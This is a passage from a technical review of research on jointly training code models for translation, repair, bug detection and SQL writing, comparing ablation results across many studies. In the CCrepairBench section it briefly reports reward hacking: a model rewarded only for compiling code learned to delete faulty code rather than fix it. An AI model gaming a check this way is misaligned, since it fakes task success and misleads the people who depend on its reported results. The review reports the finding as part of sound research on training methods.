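Vulnerability detection is the closest of the four tasks to error detection, and joint training made it worse too. Excluding prefix tuning, an adapter method that did poorly in general, the joint model was less accurate in all twelve comparisons (four models with three types of adapter each), by 1.4 to 5.5 points. This negative transfer is more consistent than any effect in the translation results.

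Their way of weighting the losses may be partly to blame. They let the model learn the task weights during training, by the same gradient descent that trains the adapter. In the joint loss L, each task's loss Lₖ has a positive weight αₖ, and the four weights add up to 1. Each weight depends on a trainable number θₖ through the softmax function, so the gradient for task k is

∂L/∂θₖ = αₖ(Lₖ − L)

If a task's loss is above the weighted average, the gradient is positive and training lowers that task's weight. The optimiser can therefore reduce the joint loss by giving hard tasks less weight instead of learning them. One scheme in *MFTCoder* does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to the task improving most slowly. Search could well have been given too little weight, since picking one function out of many tends to have a higher loss than answering yes or no.

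Akli and colleagues then trained each pair of tasks to find out what makes a good combination. They point to several factors:

- Some tasks are stable whatever their partner. Clone detection stayed between 92% and 94% on every model.
- Tasks that need similar information combine well. Clone detection and search both depend on recognising what code does, and they made the best pair. Adding search to vulnerability detection usually hurt it.
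- Benefits can run one way. Vulnerability detection gained one or two points from flaky-test prediction, which gained nothing in return.
- The model matters. Search did reasonably well in pairs on the two encoder-decoder models, but did poorly in every pair on DeepSeek-Coder.
- Adding tasks can help or hurt. Most pairs beat the four-task model, but on the smallest model, flaky-test prediction did best with all four tasks together.

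Some of the apparent transfer may come from the adapters, because the paired models used them while the specialists they were compared with had all their weights trained. For example, the vulnerability and flaky-test pair reached about 63% on vulnerabilities with Qwen, but a specialist with the same type of adapter reached 62.70%.

### What sharing saves

How much storage a shared model saves depends on the kind of fine-tuning. A 7B Qwen model takes up about 15 GB at 16 bits per weight, so three specialists with all their weights trained need about 45 GB, while one joint model needs about 15 GB. With adapters, the saving is much smaller because all three specialists can already use the same frozen model. The 7B adapter of Haque and colleagues has 20.2 million weights, or about 40 MB. Replacing three such adapters with one saves about 80 MB, which hardly justifies a loss of 20 points on translation.

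Most of the memory saved during training also comes from using adapters. Haque and colleagues measured a peak of 24.15 GB when training the joint 7B adapter and 39.92 GB when training all the weights jointly. A specialist adapter of the same size should need about as much memory as the joint one.

Joint training does not automatically save computing time either. One pass through the joint dataset of Haque and colleagues covers as many examples as one pass by each of the three specialists combined, so joint training saves time only if the joint model needs fewer passes. Akli and colleagues report that it does. By their count, the joint Qwen model processed 45% to 86% fewer tokens than the four specialists together before reaching its best validation score, and the joint DeepSeek model processed 13% to 69% fewer.

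However, they may have undercounted the tokens used to train the joint model. They multiply the number of updates by a batch size of 8, but they also say each joint update combines a batch from every task. If each of those batches has eight examples, the joint runs processed four times as many tokens as reported, and only one of the six used fewer tokens than training the specialists. The joint update counts fit this reading because they are multiples of about 31,470, which is close to the number of batches of eight in the search data.

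Training models of these sizes takes modest compute. Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of their models on four H100 GPUs, which took about 4 hours for the smaller models and 20 hours for the 7B ones. They found an average loss of at most 2.6% from joint training, which may be acceptable to a team with few resources that would rather maintain one model than two, but a team that cares mainly about translation quality has little reason to accept it.

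A better argument for sharing a model is that the tasks often follow one another. A system can use one model to translate a program, check the result and repair it, provided the model remains good at all three tasks.

### Writing, checking and correcting database queries

The most informative experiment would train one model on translation, detection and repair, then repeat the training with each task left out in turn. None of the joint-training studies discussed so far did this. The closest experiment appears to be in *ROUTE* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a system that turns English questions into SQL database queries. It does not translate between programming languages, so query writing has to substitute for that task.

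They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a general language model, on four tasks:

- writing a query that answers a question
- schema linking, which means picking out the tables and columns that the question concerns
- noise correction, which means judging whether a given query answers the question and rewriting it if it does not
- completing a query that breaks off partway

Noise correction combines error detection and repair in a single target. The target is a sentence saying whether the query is correct, followed by the correct query if it is not. The training data included correct queries, failed attempts by two language models, and queries with inserted errors such as a wrong column name.

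Qin and colleagues measured the share of queries that returned the right result on two benchmarks, SPIDER and the harder BIRD. To test correction, they gave the model queries written by Llama3-8B, then scored its revisions. Each cell gives the SPIDER score first, then the BIRD score, and a dash means the model did not answer in the required form.

| Training tasks | Writing queries | Correcting queries |
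|---|---|---|
| All four | 83.6 / 53.6 | 83.4 / 53.4 |
| All but correction | 82.8 / 51.0 | – |
| All but writing | 0.1 / 16.2 | 77.4 / 45.5 |
| All but schema linking | 81.8 / 50.9 | 76.3 / 47.4 |
| All but completion | 81.2 / 50.3 | 79.4 / 49.0 |
| Writing only | 83.1 / 52.9 | – |
| Correction only | 0.1 / 8.7 | 78.9 / 49.3 |
| No fine-tuning | 69.3 / 32.1 | 72.1 / 38.1 |

Correction gained the most from joint training. On SPIDER, the joint model scored 4.5 points higher than the model trained only on correction, and on BIRD 4.1 points higher. Removing the writing task from training eliminated the gain. But the joint model scores almost the same when correcting queries as when writing them from scratch. It may be ignoring the faulty query and writing a new one, in which case the gain doesn't show that it has become better at repair.

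For writing, the three extra tasks together added only 0.5 points on SPIDER and 0.7 on BIRD, or about 5 questions out of 1,034 and 11 out of 1,534. Removing correction lowered the scores by 0.8 and 2.6 points, but this is weak evidence that learning to correct helps a model write, because all the models trained on writing and two other tasks did worse than the one trained on writing alone. If each extra task helped, they should have done better. The differences probably come from both chance and the changing amount of training data.

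Among four other models of about 7 billion parameters, joint training raised the writing scores of Qwen2, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder by 0.3 to 2.0 points, but lowered those of Qwen2.5-Coder by 0.8 points on SPIDER and 0.5 on BIRD. Qwen2.5-Coder already had the highest SPIDER score of the four after training on writing alone, so it may have had the least to learn from the extra tasks.

The table also shows that fine-tuning a model on one task can ruin its performance on a related one. Llama3-8B wrote correct queries for 69.3% of the SPIDER questions before fine-tuning, but only 0.1% after training on correction alone. It had most likely stopped answering in the right format, since it still wrote good queries when the task was correction.

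The benefit of joint training came from keeping those skills. Qin and colleagues had the model select the relevant tables, write a query, check and correct it using any error message from the database, and rework the most complicated queries by completing them afresh. With these steps, the joint model scored 86.0 on SPIDER and 57.3 on BIRD, while the model trained only on writing queries scored 83.5 and 56.1. Most of the joint model's improvement came from selecting tables. Checking and correcting alone added only 0.3 points on SPIDER and 1.1 on BIRD, even though the model had trained for that task.

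## Whether repair training helps translation and code writing, and the reverse

The database-query experiment did not settle whether training a model to repair code makes it better at writing code. An earlier experiment addresses this question more directly, because the researchers trained on a mix of tasks that included repair and translation, then removed one task at a time.

### Removing one task at a time

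In *WaveCoder*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 19,915 examples of four tasks: code generation (57%), summarization (16%), repair (16%) and translation (11%). GPT-3.5 wrote the examples from open-source code, and GPT-4 filtered them. Yu and colleagues then repeated the training, leaving out one task at a time.

The models were tested on three related benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems with tests. In HumanEvalFix, the model repairs faulty solutions to the same problems in six languages. In HumanEvalExplain, the model describes a function and then rewrites the function from that description. All scores are pass@1.

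| Training data | Writing (HumanEval) | Repair (HumanEvalFix) | Explaining (HumanEvalExplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 49.4 | 29.0 | 34.6 |
| All four tasks | 64.0 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| Without repair | 60.9 | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Without translation | 60.9 | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Without code generation | 53.6 | 47.4 | 40.5 |
| Without summarization | 61.5 | 45.6 | 28.4 |

Fine-tuning without repair data lowered the model's repair score from 29.0% to 15.7%. Similarly, its explaining score fell below its starting point when the training left out summarization. The model had probably learned to treat every request as one of the three tasks it was trained on, much as the Llama model trained only on correction stopped writing usable queries. A lack of repair practice cannot explain the drop in repair, because the original model had not had that practice either.

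Other training sets did not have this effect. Yu and colleagues also give HumanEvalFix scores for the same base model fine-tuned on CodeAlpaca, a general set of 20,000 coding instructions (45.2%), and on a 75,000-item set from the Magicoder project (40.8%). The apparent benefit of the repair data therefore depends on the comparison. The four-task model scores 33.7 points higher than the three-task model, but only 4.2 points higher than the model trained on CodeAlpaca, which is about the same size as the four-task set. The smaller difference is probably closer to the gain in repair skill, although CodeAlpaca may contain some repair requests.

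Removing either repair or translation from the training lowered the code-writing score by 3.1 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the tasks "promote each other", but 3.1 points is only five problems out of 164, and they report no repeated runs.

Each removal also made the dataset smaller. With three passes in batches of 512, the full set gives about 117 updates, against 98 without repair, 104 without translation and 50 without code generation. The lost updates probably matter little when repair or translation is removed. When Yu and colleagues trained another model, StarCoder 15B, on 5,000 and then 20,000 of their examples, its HumanEval score rose only from 48.1% to 50.5%. But the effect of removing either task is so small that it is hard to separate from chance.

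Removing translation changed the repair score by 0.1 points, or about one bug in a thousand. The two tasks showed no sign of conflicting or helping each other. This is a fairly weak test, however, because the full set had only 2,236 translation examples.

None of the three benchmarks involves translation, so the experiment cannot show whether the repair examples made the model a better translator.

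### From C++ compile errors to Python problems

Training a model on repair alone is a cleaner test of how repair affects code writing. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to repair C++ programs that do not compile, then tested them on writing Python. To get the faulty programs, they had Qwen3-32B write programs meant to trigger each C++ error on a list from Microsoft's documentation. They kept only those for which the compiler's message matched the intended error.

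They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts. In the supervised version, the model learned to reproduce about 14,000 corrections written by Qwen3-32B. In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote eight repairs for each faulty program. A repair earned 0.5 if a larger language model judged it a genuine fix, and another 0.5 if it also compiled.

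The judge was necessary because a model can make code compile without fixing it. When only compiling earned a reward, the model learned to delete the faulty code, so 97.0% of its repairs compiled but just 0.9% were genuine fixes.

With the full reward, the 1.5B model's share of genuine fixes rose from 49.9% to 70.8%, compared with 62.1% after supervised training. The 0.5B model rose from 32.8% to 58.2%. These figures come from the same kind of judge that gave the rewards. The judge agreed only moderately with human experts, though about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

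The next table shows how their Python performance changed. MBPP is a set of beginner-level problems, and the plus versions of both benchmarks have stricter tests.

| Model and training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, original | 40.2 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 39.9 |
| 0.5B, reinforcement | 56.7 | 51.2 | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| 1.5B, original | 54.9 | 50.0 | 63.8 | 56.6 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 57.1 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
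| 1.5B, reinforcement | 56.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |

At 1.5B parameters, repair training made little difference to code writing. Reinforcement learning raised scores by one or two points on three of the four tests and lowered the fourth by 0.3. Supervised training raised scores by up to 3.4 points but lowered MBPP+ by 1.6. The supervised 1.5B model scored higher than the reinforcement learning model on HumanEval and HumanEval+, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning consistently beat both the original models and supervised training. Their table includes no supervised 0.5B model.

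The 0.5B model gained more than 16 points on every test, although its training included no Python and no problems to solve from scratch.

One possible explanation is that the model learned to format its answers correctly. Small models often mix code with remarks or leave a code block unclosed, and an automatic scorer then fails a correct program. Training that rewards only usable code would discourage these formatting mistakes.

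The effect of presentation can easily be this large. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, a study of code translation, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers after extracting the code in different ways. Codestral, a 22B code model, scored 23.68% when they removed only the code-block markers and 56.29% with a more tolerant method. Llama 3 scored 0% with a strict method and 17.91% with the tolerant one.

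However, answer format does not fully explain the 0.5B result. The model gained 16.5 points on one test and 16.4 on each of the other three, finishing within half a point of the trained 1.5B model on all four, but it remained 12.6 points behind on C++ repair. Better formatting should not bring a model level with one three times its size. A mistake in the evaluation, such as loading the wrong model, would produce this pattern, although there is no direct evidence of one.

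Sun and colleagues do not report how many answers failed to parse before and after training, though this would be easy to check. Until someone reproduces the 0.5B result, the 1.5B figures are a better guide to how repair training affects code writing.

### Carrying repair skill into rarer languages

Repair skill might also transfer between programming languages, which would be useful for languages such as Ruby and Rust that have far fewer published bug fixes than C++. In *RunBugRun*, Prenner and Robbes (2023) reported initial evidence of such transfer in a fine-tuned CodeT5, using a dataset of 450,000 buggy contest programs in eight languages.

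One obstacle to transfer is that a model fine-tuned on repairs in one language may keep writing that language when tested on another. In *HELO-APR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 10,000 C++ repairs and tested it on Ruby. It repaired 5.88% of the bugs, up from 2.17% before fine-tuning, but 31.58% of its first answers were valid C++ instead of Ruby. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B made this mistake in 4.64% of its answers.

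Their solution was to convert the C++ bugs into Ruby and Rust before training. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did most of the work in four steps:

1. It discards bugs that cannot exist in the new language, such as errors in C++ pointer arithmetic.
2. It translates the corrected C++ program and preserves the structure around the place where the bug was. For example, if the bug was `i <= n` instead of `i < n`, the Ruby version needs an explicit bound. Idiomatic Ruby would often use `each`, which has no bound to get wrong.
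3. The translation has to pass tests that cover at least 90% of the lines and branches of the C++ program.
4. It puts the bug back in up to five different ways, and the pipeline keeps the version that best reproduces the original failures.

The second step has to balance writing natural Ruby against preserving the bug. When the translator preserved the C++ structure throughout, the Ruby was unnatural, and DeepSeek-Coder repaired 31.58% of the Ruby bugs after the full training. With no constraint on structure, translation changed some of the bugs, and the model repaired 38.08%. It repaired 41.80% when the translator preserved the structure only around the bug. Checking the pairs with tests mattered even more, since models trained on unchecked pairs repaired very little.

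Wang, Yang and colleagues then trained an adapter in three stages. In the first, the model repaired C++ code. In the second, its input was a C++ bug with its fix and the same bug in Ruby or Rust, and it had to produce the matching Ruby or Rust fix. In the third, it repaired Ruby or Rust code without a C++ example. The table gives pass@1 averaged over Ruby and Rust.

| Training | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
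|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 31.17 |
| C++ repair only | 4.10 | 35.32 |
| The model's own faulty Ruby and Rust, with fixes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.12 | 39.42 |
| Translated bugs only (stage 3) | 9.16 | 40.81 |
| Side-by-side examples, then translated bugs (stages 2 and 3) | 10.34 | 43.47 |
| C++ repair, then translated bugs (stages 1 and 3) | 10.65 | 43.59 |
| All three stages | 11.97 | 48.65 |

More than half of the improvement comes from having repair examples in the right language. Translated bugs alone account for 9.6 of DeepSeek-Coder's 17.5 points and 7.5 of CodeLlama's 10.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 had already translated the bugs, so this part of the improvement is not really transfer inside the trained model.

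The transfer from C++ is the gain from adding stage 1 to a model that also trains on translated bugs. DeepSeek-Coder gains 2.8 points without the side-by-side stage and 5.2 points with it, while CodeLlama gains about 1.5 points either way. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 323 Ruby and 173 Rust bugs, so the 5.2 points are about 23 extra repairs. Wang, Yang and colleagues scored one randomly sampled answer per bug, which adds some noise, but the three-stage version came first in both languages with both models.

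They also tested the models on 1,000 bugs from real Ruby projects, where DeepSeek-Coder's BLEU score against the developers' fixes rose from 58.13 to 73.93. Faulty code is already very similar to its corrected version, so this increase is weak evidence that the repairs work.

*HELO-APR* trained its models only on repair and did not test whether this changed their translation ability. It is therefore evidence that repair skill can transfer between programming languages and that translation is a good way to make training data, but not that learning to translate helps a model repair code.

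### Using the tasks together without joint training

Several recent systems run translation and repair one after the other, without training the model on either task. Their gains are not evidence of transfer, because the model's weights do not change, so one skill cannot have improved the other.

The simplest version is to translate a program, run the tests, and give the model one chance to fix whatever failed. Kowalczuk and colleagues did this with five open models from the Mistral family, used as published. The programs were mostly contest solutions in Go, Java and Python, and the target languages also included C# and Rust. The repair prompt contained the original program, the failed translation, and either the error message or the failing test. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

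| Model | Correct at first | Correct after one repair round | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 56.29% | 70.33% | 32% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 27.53% | 32.70% | 7% |
| Mixtral | 23.14% | 33.20% | 13% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 22.71% | 26.12% | 4% |
| Mistral | 8.51% | 11.65% | 3% |

Across the five models Kowalczuk and colleagues compare, translation quality and repair ability are closely related. Codestral is best at both, Mistral is worst at both, and only Mixtral and Dolphin-Mixtral rank differently on the two tasks. The researchers nevertheless conclude that repair ability does not directly follow translation quality.

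The conclusion has stronger support when each model is compared with its own fine-tuned version. The Dolphin models are Mistral and Mixtral with further fine-tuning on data that included code. That fine-tuning raised Mistral's translation score by 14 points but barely changed the share of its failures that it could repair. Dolphin-Mixtral translated better than Mixtral but repaired about half as large a share of its failures. So a model can apparently get better at translation without getting better at repair. However, the training data was not specifically about translation, and technical limits may have affected the repair scores. Some repair prompts were too long for the model to process, and on one dataset the share of Dolphin-Mistral's programs that failed to compile rose from 51% to 71% after its repairs.

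It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from repair. The model still receives the original program, so it can translate it again without using the failed draft. Because its outputs are partly random, some second attempts would succeed without any feedback. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not compare retrying with feedback to retrying without it.

### Translating a bug in order to fix it

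*Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (Luo, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses translation to help repair. Its system, LANTERN, first has a model try to repair a bug directly. If that fails, the model chooses another programming language, translates the faulty program into it, repairs it there and translates the result back. If the program still fails its tests, the system tries another language, for up to 11 rounds.

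They tested it with DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, on 5,068 contest bugs in 11 languages. The score was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes all the tests. Rust gained the most, rising 22.09 points from 65.58%. Go gained 11.31 points and PHP gained 9.33.

Some of LANTERN's gain comes from having more attempts. When Luo and colleagues let the model keep trying in the original language, LANTERN still finished 16.55 points ahead on Rust and about 7 points ahead on Go and PHP. ChatRepair, which stays in one language and gives the model feedback on each failure in a conversation, gained 18.31 points on Rust, less than four points behind LANTERN. LANTERN had the highest score in nine of the 11 languages.

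Translation seems to help partly because it is imperfect. Only about 64% of the test results stayed in the same category (such as passing, wrong answer or compile error) after the model translated the faulty programs. Many compile errors disappeared. One C program lacked a semicolon, but its Python translation passed because Python does not need one. Because a bug may be lost when it is translated directly, *HELO-APR* has a good reason to translate the correct program and put the bug back afterwards.

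Translating a program into another language can also lead the model to a different solution. One Python program was too slow because it checked every number in a range. After translating it into C++, the model replaced the search with a much faster method, which it kept when translating the program back into Python. Translating back is fairly safe, though it broke 7.56% of the successful repairs.

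All of this requires a model that is already good at both tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran LANTERN with their two smaller models and found much less benefit. LANTERN raised CodeLlama's average pass@1 on Ruby and Rust from 1.67% to 3.67% and DeepSeek-Coder's from 31.17% to 34.36%, while training raised them to 11.97% and 48.65%. With five attempts instead of one, DeepSeek-Coder did almost as well with LANTERN (56.75%) as with training (58.00%). A team with a strong model and plenty of computing time may therefore not need to train for repair in rare languages, but a team with a 7B model probably does.

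### Translating into a language the model hardly knows

In *Boosting Automatic Java-to-Cangjie Translation with Multi-Stage LLM Training and Error Repair*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both training and repair to translate Java into Cangjie, a new language for Huawei's HarmonyOS. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages, none of which included repair. The stages used 6,779 entries from the Cangjie documentation, then 3,241 Cangjie programs with descriptions, and finally 2,140 pairs of Java and Cangjie programs.

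After training, 50.30% of the model's translations behaved like the original code. This rose to 56.97% when the model could also analyse its failures and revise the code. Showing it similar errors from a collection of 217 past repairs worked better, at 61.21%, and combining the two methods reached 63.64%. The percentages correspond to 165 test programs, so the combined methods fixed 22 translations.

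Liang and colleagues used the 217 past repairs only as examples in prompts. Fine-tuning the model on them and then measuring its first drafts would have been a small test of whether repair training improves translation.

Their experiment gives some evidence that practice at writing code helps translation. When they kept the Cangjie programs in the second stage but removed the descriptions, the share of correct translations before any repair fell from 50.30% to 45.45%. The drop is only eight programs, but it is consistent with the strong results that Haque and colleagues got from training on translation and generation together. The benefit would plausibly be larger in a language that the model barely saw in pretraining.

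As in the other two systems, the tests that guide the repairs also produce the final score, which may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Which directions have evidence

The main gap in the research is how repair training affects translation. The existing contest data from Khan and colleagues would be enough to study this, because it covers both tasks and includes tests for scoring them. One could train several models on the same translation pairs, add repair examples in the target language to the training data for half of them, and compare how many translations pass the tests.

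The table gives the change in score from adding each kind of training. "No test" means none of the studies discussed so far measured that direction. Effects are in percentage points of passing programs unless the table gives another measure, and most come from a single training run.

| Added training | Tested on | Model and study | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Writing Python | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Yu and colleagues | +3.1 |
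| Repair of C++ compile errors | Writing Python | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Sun and colleagues | −1.6 to +3.4 |
| Repair of C++ compile errors | Writing Python | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Sun and colleagues | +16.4 to +16.5, perhaps not skill |
| Repair in C++ | Repair in Ruby and Rust | CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Wang, Yang and colleagues | +1.5 to +5.2 |
| Translation | Repair | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Yu and colleagues | +0.1 |
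| Translation | Writing Python | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Yu and colleagues | +3.1 |
| Translation | Writing Java and Python | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Haque and colleagues | +6.5 and +0.5 |
| Code generation | Repair | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Yu and colleagues | +2.0 |
| Query writing | Query correction | Llama3-8B, Qin and colleagues | +6.0 and +7.9, perhaps by rewriting |
| Code generation | Translation, Java to C# and back | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Haque and colleagues | +6.9 and −0.3 CodeBLEU |
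| Descriptions of Cangjie programs | Translation, Java to Cangjie | Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues | +4.9 |
| Repair | Translation | – | No test |
| Error detection | Translation | – | No test |
| Translation | Error detection | – | No test |

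## Whether learning to detect errors helps a model fix them

A programmer fixing a bug normally notices that something is wrong, finds the faulty line and works out the cause before writing a correction. Training a model on the earlier steps may therefore improve the last one, but this is not guaranteed, because a model does not have to go through the steps in order and can be good at one and poor at the next.

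### Four separate abilities

The faulty Java draft of `hourOfDay` shows how these abilities can come apart:

- A model may say that the draft is faulty only because most drafts in its training data were. It would be right without having found anything.
- It may locate the fault in line 2 because lines with arithmetic are often wrong, but be unable to explain the problem.
- It may explain that the remainder is negative for dates before 1970, then write `Math.abs(t % 86400)`. At 23:00 on 31 December 1969, that version returns 1 instead of 23.
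- It may produce a correct function by translating the Python again from scratch, without having found any fault in the draft.

*COAST* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures similar abilities separately. The model has to identify which of two similar programs is faulty, which of four lines contains the bug, and which of four types the error belongs to. It also has to repair faulty contest programs, and the repaired programs must pass tests. An answer to the two-program question counts only if the model chooses correctly with the programs shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% on it, the same as on the other two multiple-choice tasks.

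| Model | Which program | Which line | Which type | Repair (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.9% | 57.6% | 36.6% | 29.6% |

DeepSeek-Coder repaired more programs than Llama3, although it did no better than guessing on the other tasks. This is partly because of how it answered questions. For example, it called nearly every error a "logical error", whatever the code contained. The repair task also used different programs from the other three tasks. The scores therefore show that a model can repair code without being able to answer questions about errors, but they don't show that it repairs code without noticing the errors.

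### An early joint model

The case for training the two skills together is older than today's large code models. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, trained a small recurrent network to handle a single kind of bug, the use of the wrong variable. If the last line of the Python `hour_of_day` were `return t // 3600`, for example, the faulty token would be `t`, and the correct variable, `s`, would already appear in the line above. The network can therefore repair the bug by pointing at existing tokens, without writing any code:

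1. It reads the program and computes a representation of each token in its context.
2. The location pointer assigns each token a probability of being the bug. In this example, most of the probability should go to the `t` in the last line. In a correct program, it should go to a special "no-fault" token.
3. The repair pointer assigns probabilities to the same tokens, and should favour the places where `s` appears.

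The loss is the sum of the two pointers' losses, so both tasks train the same representation. The method could not fix the `%` in the Java draft, because `floorMod` appears nowhere in the program.

Vasic and colleagues compared this network with one that had only the repair pointer. To find bugs, the repair-only network hid each variable in turn, predicted what belonged there, and reported a bug if its prediction differed from the code.

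On Python functions with inserted bugs, the joint network located and fixed 65.7% of the bugs and wrongly flagged 15.5% of correct functions. The repair-only network located and fixed at most 55.8%, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 57.8% of correct functions. At a stricter setting, with a false-alarm rate closer to the joint network's (18.9%), it fixed 39.7%.

Of 4,592 probable bugs from industrial projects, the joint network fixed 15.8% and the repair-only network fixed 4.5%. Locating the bug was harder than choosing the fix. The joint network found the right place in 21.9% of cases and chose the right variable in nearly three quarters of those. It also flagged about a third of the correct functions, or roughly 19 false alarms for each successful repair.

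These results show that training a network to locate bugs is worthwhile, but not that learning to locate bugs makes it better at repairing them. The repair-only network was at a disadvantage because the hidden variable was always the only possible error in training, but when the network searched for a bug, the error was usually somewhere else. Vasic and colleagues found that an error elsewhere in the function lowered its repair accuracy by 4.6 points, or 8.4 points if the error was close by. A test of transfer would have compared the joint network with two separate networks, one to locate bugs and one to repair them.

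### Adding detection labels to the same bugs

In *Detect-Localize-Repair*, Bui, Wang and Hoi (2022) compared one model fine-tuned on three tasks with a specialist fine-tuned for each. The joint model, a 220-million-parameter CodeT5, learned to judge whether a function was buggy, rank its lines by how likely they were to be faulty, and write the corrected version. All the labels came from the same bug fixes on GitHub, so the joint model had more labels than each specialist, but no extra programs.

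| Task and measure | Java, specialist | Java, joint | Python, specialist | Python, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (F1) | 59.28 | 63.46 | 52.93 | 54.83 |
| Locating (score for the top-ranked line) | 24.40 | 26.78 | 24.59 | 26.98 |
| Repair (exact match with the developer's fix) | 7.30% | 10.30% | 6.01% | 6.30% |

The joint model did better on all three tasks in both languages. On Java, it produced about 460 more exact repairs in a test of 15,250 functions, too many to attribute to the choice of test functions. The gain on Python was only 0.3 points. Each Java bug affected a single line, while Python bugs could affect several, so learning to pick out one line may have helped more with Java.

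This is the most direct evidence that detection training can help repair, but it comes from a small, old model, and Bui and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also always trained detection and locating together, so either could have caused the gain. The much higher repair figure in their introduction, 46.93%, is a BLEU score, not the share of bugs repaired.

Training on repair did not produce a good detector. When Bui and colleagues used the Java repair specialist as a detector, its F1 was 50.94, well below the detection specialist's 59.28. Even with shared weights, the joint model could also label a function correct and then rewrite it.

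*COAST* offers some evidence on explanations. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and Llama3 on all four of their tasks, in three versions. The table gives the repair scores.

| Targets for the three multiple-choice tasks | Targets for repair | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Code only | 43.5% | 42.5% |
| Answer with explanation | Code only | 49.5% | 41.8% |
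| Answer with explanation | Code with explanation | 38.7% | 32.6% |

The first two rows use the same repair data, so the difference between them comes from the other tasks. Learning to explain errors raised DeepSeek-Coder's repair score by six points but slightly lowered Llama3's. Adding explanations to the repair targets lowered both models' scores, as it did in the experiments on Lean proofs. A developer who wants to train on explanations should probably put them in the detection examples and keep the repair targets as plain code. Every version included some detection tasks, so the total effect of detection training on repair is unknown.

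Detection can also help repair without any transfer, by showing the repair model where the error is. *A Deep Dive into Large Language Models for Automated Bug Localization* (2024) describes a system that uses one model to locate bugs and another to fix them, and reports that well-designed prompts marking the faulty tokens make the fixes significantly more accurate. *RepairLLaMA* (2023) also found location marks crucial, and argues that models have to learn to use them in fine-tuning because pretraining does not include them. These are good reasons to include a detector, but it could just as well be a separate model.

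### Why a repair model may copy the bug

A repair model that has not learned to find errors may return its input unchanged. Samant (2025), in *Syntax Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned a 60.5-million-parameter version of CodeT5 on 52,364 pairs of buggy and fixed Java methods. Of the model's outputs, 94% parsed, but none exactly matched the developer's fix. In eight of the ten test cases Samant inspected, the model copied the buggy method.

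Ding and colleagues saw a similar tendency with one-line fixes, and a small calculation shows how low the loss can be when a model does this. The methods in Samant's data averaged about 85 tokens. Suppose a fix changes one of them, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to copying each token and 0.01 to the correct replacement. Its loss is then

(84 × 0.01 + 4.6) / 85 ≈ 0.064

Samant's model reached 0.076 on held-out data, so a model that finds no bugs at all could have a loss that low.

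Samant's argument that the loss rewards copying as the safe choice applies mainly when the model cannot tell where the bug is. If each of the 85 tokens is equally likely to be wrong, the model minimizes its loss by giving the original token a probability of 84/85 at every position. If it then outputs the most probable text, it will copy the whole method.

A model may copy a wrong token even when it assigns more probability to changing it than to keeping it. For example, if it assigns 40% to the original variable and 15% to each of four alternatives, the total probability of a change is 60%, but the original is still the most likely single choice.

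A model cannot identify the faulty line by copying the code, so the detection loss pushes it to learn directly how faulty code differs from correct code, as long as such a short target gets enough weight. This is a good reason to expect detection training to help with repair, but Samant did not test it.

The 94% figure came from checks on 100 examples. It is less impressive than it seems because the bugs were mostly errors of meaning, so the buggy code already parsed and a copy of it would too. The lack of any exact matches is also slightly suspicious. Samant estimates that 5% to 8% of the pairs have no meaningful difference between the buggy and fixed versions, so a model that copies its input should get at least a few of those right. Formatting differences may have hidden some correct outputs, as they prevented a match in one inspected case.

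Samant also blames the model's size and the dataset, which replaces variable names with placeholders such as `VAR_1` and so removes clues about which variable belongs where. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and Samant did not compile or run any of the repairs.

### Writing repairs and the tests that check them

In a much larger and more recent experiment, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-30B, both to repair code and to write tests that detect bad repairs. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real Python projects, with 230 for training and the other 270 for testing.

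For each problem, the same model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) and a test to check it, so the generator and verifier share all their weights. Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on earlier repair attempts, counting the better ones more heavily. They then used reinforcement learning, with a large reward for a correct patch and a smaller one for a good test.

Their software scores a test by making wrong variants of the patch and counting how many the test catches. If the patch were the corrected `hourOfDay`, one variant might change `floorMod` back to `%`, and only a test with a date before 1970 would catch it.

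After training, Mohsin and colleagues combined the generator and verifier from the original model with those from the trained one.

| Generator | Verifier | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 31.9% |
| Original | Trained | 36.5% |
| Trained | Original | 38.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 43.0% |

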